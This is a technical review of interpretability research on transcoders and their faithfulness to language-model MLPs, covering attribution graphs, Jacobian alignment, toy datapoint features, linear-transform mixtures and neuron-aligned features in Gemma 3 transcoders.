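A single transcoder feature can represent $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with two constant slopes and a bias. More complicated dependence on context needs more features. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. If a feature reads the two numbers directly, its pre-activation is the sum of a contribution from each. The pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature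 can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has intermediate features for specific combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

Constant weights also help with the earlier question about Polish surnames, because a researcher can compare all of a feature's possible inputs without choosing a text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of one feature in GPT-2 Small's first transcoder by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature responds to several kinds of European surname.

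Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 random transcoder features showed a clear pattern, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Constant slopes that the model never uses

Attention can carry a feature's effect to other tokens, and normalization rescales it. To keep the slopes constant within a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. They also add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants. In the resulting attribution graph, each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

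The slope through an attention head is a fixed product of weights multiplied by the attention from one token to another. If that attention is half as large on another prompt, this part of the slope halves. The graph doesn't show why the attention has its value, which is sometimes the most important part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

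Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the slope that doesn't pass through attention a virtual weight. It is the same on every prompt, apart from the rescaling by normalization. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight therefore uses the sum of the upstream feature's decoder vectors that are written before the downstream feature reads.

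Many of these constant weights have no practical effect. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some nonzero dot product. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

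To filter out this interference, they multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by an average upstream activation that gives more weight to tokens where the downstream feature is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i]}$$

This made the strongest connections of the game feature much easier to interpret. But it ranks some tiny weights highly because the features they connect are often active together, and it handles inhibition badly. If an upstream feature always prevents a downstream one from activating, the two are never active together and the score is zero.

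### What interventions on the graphs can test

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. These experiments are weak tests of a single edge, because the procedure almost guarantees that direct edges pass. It holds the MLP outputs over a range of layers at precomputed values and freezes attention. If the range extends to the layer where the downstream feature takes its input, the change can reach that feature only along the edge's linear path. The experiments are more informative about effects after that range, where the change has to pass through the model's real MLPs.

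To test such chains, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the activations of later features. They compared these effects with each pair's total influence over all paths in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs rank pairs fairly well. But the comparison used absolute values and doesn't test whether the predicted signs or sizes are right.

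In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues changed an upstream feature in both the original model and the replacement, then compared how the two models' internal states shifted. One layer after the intervention, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement's shift has the best possible size, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained. The errors grew over later layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones. They suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the error in the shift's size.

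The detailed case studies mostly agreed with the graphs. On "36+59=", reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, and the tens digit stayed the same, as expected if separate paths handle the last digit and the approximate size. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning, applied to 6+6, predicts 92.

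Cross-layer transcoders may also simplify the computation too much. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph also left out the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the per-layer graph included. If the model computes the answer as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph replaces several nonlinear steps with a single constant slope.

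### A feature with the right output and the wrong slopes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case where a transcoder fits the outputs but computes them differently. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input separately, which needs two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder learns almost exactly the right features. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same point, $p$, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The original layer does nothing special at $p$, but the transcoder learned a new feature for it:

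$$p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

This datapoint feature detects $p$ and writes $p$, which is the correct output. The ordinary features for the first three inputs rotated so that they no longer activate at $p$. The transcoder can handle this example with one active feature instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty. Olah varied how often the point repeats and how strong the penalty is, and found that the product of the two determines whether datapoint features form.

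The slopes at $p$ are wrong. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the feature's activation at $p$ is exactly 1. The slopes from the first three inputs to the first three outputs are then

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the real layer falls. In the transcoder, all three outputs fall to 0.9, as long as its other features stay off. An attribution graph for $p$ would show nine equally strong connections where the real layer has three.

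Jacobian alignment measures this disagreement as the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into a list. Here it is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, although the outputs match perfectly.

The toy model shows only that this can happen. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and argues that the divergence has limits because each transcoder replaces just one layer and must match the model's state at every step. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence about the vectors that features write. In its model, the MLP's output is by construction a sum of a few known vectors, so researchers can check whether a dictionary finds them. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for transcoders than for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. However, a correct slope also requires the right encoder row,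 which this comparison doesn't cover.

### Adding the Jacobian to the training objective

If the outputs don't determine the slopes, training can include the slopes as well. Olah adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. Computing every entry for a large model would be very expensive. But the same quantity equals an average over random vectors $v$:

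$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

where the constant $K$ depends on how one draws $v$. A product such as $J_{\text{MLP}}\,v$ is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction $v$, and automatic differentiation computes it without constructing the whole matrix.

In the toy example, the difference between the matrices has zeros on the diagonal and −1 in the other six entries, so its squared norm is 6. Suppose each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, in which case $K = 1$. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give a penalty of 12, and the other six give 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, which equals the squared norm. A single random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out during training.

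The penalty removed the datapoint feature. The ordinary features involved in the repeated point stayed slightly rotated, so the transcoder still didn't quite match the original layer.

A transcoder could also lower this penalty without learning the right computation. Olah compares this to gradient masking, in which models trained to resist adversarial attacks learn to manipulate their gradients. A feature can have large weights, which give it a large slope, and a very negative bias, which keeps its activation tiny. For example, suppose a feature computes $\text{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ and writes a vector of length 0.1. At $x = 1$ it adds a slope of 1 to the layer, but its activation is 0.01 and its output has length 0.001. If $x$ falls below 0.999, the feature switches off and its slope disappears.

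An ordinary L1 penalty on activations hardly discourages such a feature. Olah uses a tanh penalty, which treats active features more equally and so helps significantly. Another option would be to penalize each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which takes little compute to estimate from the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors.

### Replacing features with linear transforms

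A transcoder has another difficulty in matching the MLP's Jacobian. With ReLU or JumpReLU features, its own Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

Each active feature responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction, so it contributes a rank-1 matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian. With 50 active features, the Jacobian has rank at most 50, so small changes in many input directions have no effect on the transcoder's output. A real MLP usually responds at least slightly to changes in most directions.

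Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the features with low-rank matrices that switch on and off:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

Each transform $t$ has a gate that determines, from the input, how strongly the transform acts. The matrix $U_tV_t$ maps the input vector to an output vector. The transforms have ranks from 32 to 512, so a single active transform can respond to hundreds of independent directions.

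In an 18-layer model, the mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same number of active units. Alignment also seemed to fall as the transcoders grew, but was more stable for the mixtures. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit on rank. The mixtures also fitted outputs better. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, although the researchers note that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results.

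The better match comes at the cost of constant slopes. Differentiating the formula, with $g_t = e_t \cdot x - b_t$, gives

$$J = \sum_t \left[\phi(g_t)\,U_tV_t + \phi'(g_t)\,(U_tV_t\,x)\,e_t^{\top}\right]$$

The slope between an SAE feature before the layer and one after it therefore depends on which transforms are active and how strongly. A gated MLP has the same kind of context dependence. Researchers can at least name the transforms that carry an edge, as Lindsey and colleagues do in their attribution graphs. Some transforms seem to perform a recognisable operation, but others, such as a "France" transform that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, add little to the explanation.

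*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) uses a closely related design, with full-rank transforms that share parameters. In tests with 60 sparse layers across four language models, this design preserved the models' performance notably better than transcoders did. Those tests compare outputs, so they don't show that the slopes match. The same paper describes skip transcoders, which add one fixed matrix from input to output. This matrix can have any rank and contributes the same slope on every token, so it could match the average part of the MLP's Jacobian but wouldn't make the slopes depend on context.

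### Where a transcoder's alignment comes from

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment feature by feature in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 to learn whether transcoder features capture structure beyond the MLP's own neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

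At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's alignment with the MLP was about 0.3. Its neuron features alone reached the same score, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active much more often than the others. In the sparser of the two transcoders for this layer, with a looser cutoff of 0.6, they make up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of the activations.

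Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the measurement on six transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models, using 64 short web texts. In late layers, the scores for the full transcoder and for its neuron features alone were almost identical in all six. At most depths, the other features scored around 0.1, with an unexplained exception in the last few layers.

A score of 0.3 is low. Even after rescaling the transcoder's Jacobian to fit as well as possible, 91% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian would remain unexplained. But no transcoder with so few active features could reach 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the highest possible score from the Jacobian's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the MLP responds along a set of independent input directions:

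$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}$$

Here $r$ is the number of active features. The sparser transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 47 active features per token, and the model's vectors have 2,560 entries. If the MLP responded equally strongly in every direction, the ceiling would be 0.14. The measured value is 0.3, so a few dozen directions account for a disproportionate share of the MLP's response.

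They also compared transcoders with a version of the MLP that keeps only its most active neurons, as many as the transcoder has active features. In late layers, this pruned MLP scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder and got most of the way to the ceiling. Part of this advantage is built in, because the pruned MLP's Jacobian is the original one with most neurons removed, so it uses the MLP's own derivatives at the same token. A transcoder feature has one fixed slope whenever it is active, while a gated neuron's slope usually grows with its activation, so even a feature that copied a neuron's directions perfectly would miss this variation.

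The similarity scores also depend on the choice of coordinates, so a score of 0.3 in one model may not be comparable to 0.3 in another. Gemma 3 applies another normalization after each MLP. If the Jacobians were compared after this normalization, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with its weights would dominate the cosine similarity at many layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compare the Jacobians before it.

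Their results may explain why larger transcoders match the Jacobian less well. In TopK transcoders they trained for layer 22, the share of activations from neuron features fell from 25.0% with 32,000 features to 12.8% with a million. If neuron features account for most of the alignment, larger TopK transcoders should score lower. But in their JumpReLU transcoders the share stayed near 47% at every size, so this explanation may not apply to the transcoders of Lindsey and colleagues.

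The cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs could have a similar problem. In two public examples, the more of its output a feature wrote to later layers, the less similar it was to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This evidence is indirect, since Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't measure the Jacobian alignment of these transcoders.

### Are the other features real?

If features outside the neuron group arose by chance during training, retraining the transcoder shouldn't reproduce them. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Many other features in a larger TopK transcoder had barely moved from their random starting directions.

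JumpReLU gave a different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 appeared in both runs, but there were only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the stable features therefore had no matching neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This matters for the alignment results because the Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU.

Such features could be stable across training runs and still have slopes that don't match the MLP's, because the training data and objective can produce them reliably. For example, the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model arises from a repeated example and the sparsity penalty, so we should expect it to return in every run on the same data.

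Training can make features more similar to neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder rows to neuron directions, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. A related method adds a training term that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. It gave higher Jacobian alignment than standard training, but also a slightly larger reconstruction error and less accurate language model predictions.

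### How much alignment should we want?

A perfect match between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's may not be desirable. Olah argues that a model which represents more features than it has neurons will have a blurred Jacobian. If a feature uses ten neurons and each of them also serves other features, activating the feature makes the MLP sensitive to those other features' directions too. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A good explanation could leave out the small ones.

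A simple calculation shows how much this could lower the score. Suppose ten neurons are fully switched on, and each has an input vector and an output vector of length 1. A fraction $s$ of each vector's squared length lies along the direction of the intended feature, and the rest points in unrelated directions. A replacement that computes only the intended feature has an alignment of

$$\frac{10s}{\sqrt{10 + 90s^2}}$$

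This is 0.88 if half of each vector serves the feature, but only 0.30 if a tenth does. A score of 0.3 could therefore come from a replacement that has exactly the right feature and omits only interference. It could also come from one with the wrong features, since Olah's example scored 0.58 even though the original layer had no interference.

If the smaller singular values are interference, the methods are also harder to compare. Linear transforms score higher partly because they can have a higher rank, so some of their improvement may come from reproducing interference. Pruned neurons have the same advantage because each neuron keeps all its side effects. Dividing each score by the highest score possible at its rank would correct for the limit on rank, but not for interference within the largest singular values.

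Someone who uses the slope to learn what a feature normally does can reasonably ignore interference, meaning small accidental effects. But the slope has to include interference to predict what happens after changing the feature, because the MLP responds to the change through all its weights, including the ones that cause interference.

Alignment also weights every input direction equally, although the model may rarely use most of them. The slope from upstream feature $j$ to downstream feature $i$ is $e_i^{\top} J\,d_j$, so it depends on the Jacobian only along $d_j$ and $e_i$. A transcoder with an overall alignment of 0.3 could get the slopes between common features almost right and get the rest wrong, or the reverse. Comparing slopes only between pairs of active SAE features would be more useful for circuit diagrams.

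This may help explain why the cosine similarity of 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found is so much higher than 0.3. They changed features that the model uses instead of testing every direction. If their comparison covers the whole residual stream, it also includes the original change, which travels along the skip path in both models. Suppose the two MLP responses have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and each is at right angles to the original change and 0.63 times as large. The total similarity is then $(1 + 0.3 \times 0.4)/(1 + 0.4) = 0.8$. The models and transcoders also differed, so the two numbers don't contradict each other.

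### Larger changes

Jacobian alignment describes only infinitesimal changes, so it can be misleadingly high or low for larger ones. The barely active feature in the gradient-masking example has the right slope at one point but loses it after a tiny step. Conversely, a transcoder that reproduces the MLP's output at two inputs also reproduces the difference between those outputs, even if its slopes at both inputs are wrong. Training on many texts encourages this agreement, but only between inputs that resemble the training data. Removing one feature while keeping all the others may produce an input that never occurs naturally.

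Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they measured faithfulness only through Jacobians and not through interventions. One of their case studies does include interventions, though, and its results are harder to reconcile with the idea that only neuron features matter. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 87 transcoder features that write to the directions the model uses for addition. Of these, 63 closely matched the output directions of known addition neurons, and 24 matched less well. They subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output and measured accuracy on addition problems:

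| Features removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 24 weaker matches | no noticeable change |
| 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 weaker matches are artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the 63 close matches lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the close matches alone, so the weaker matches seem to matter a great deal once the close ones are gone. The effects of the two groups are not additive, so testing either group alone gives a poor estimate of its importance.

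In the same study, pruned neurons reconstruct the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders but preserve the language model's predictions better. This could mean that the right slopes matter more for behavior than reconstruction error suggests. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the pruned neurons an extra linear map, trained partly to match the model's predictions, and used public transcoders without this adjustment. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with a different decomposition method and avoids this kind of mismatch by training all of them to match the model's predictions.

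It also describes a way to test larger changes without choosing features to edit. Researchers can replace one MLP at a time, or replace all of them and give each transcoder either the original model's activations or activations that include the errors of earlier transcoders. A transcoder that computed the same function as its MLP would do about equally well in all three cases. If it does much worse when it receives earlier errors, it probably responds to changes in its input differently from the MLP. The size of those changes depends on the errors the transcoders happen to make, so the test doesn't isolate the slope between any two features. To isolate that slope, one could run the same sweep through the MLP and through its transcoder, with the same SAE features on both sides, and compare the two curves.
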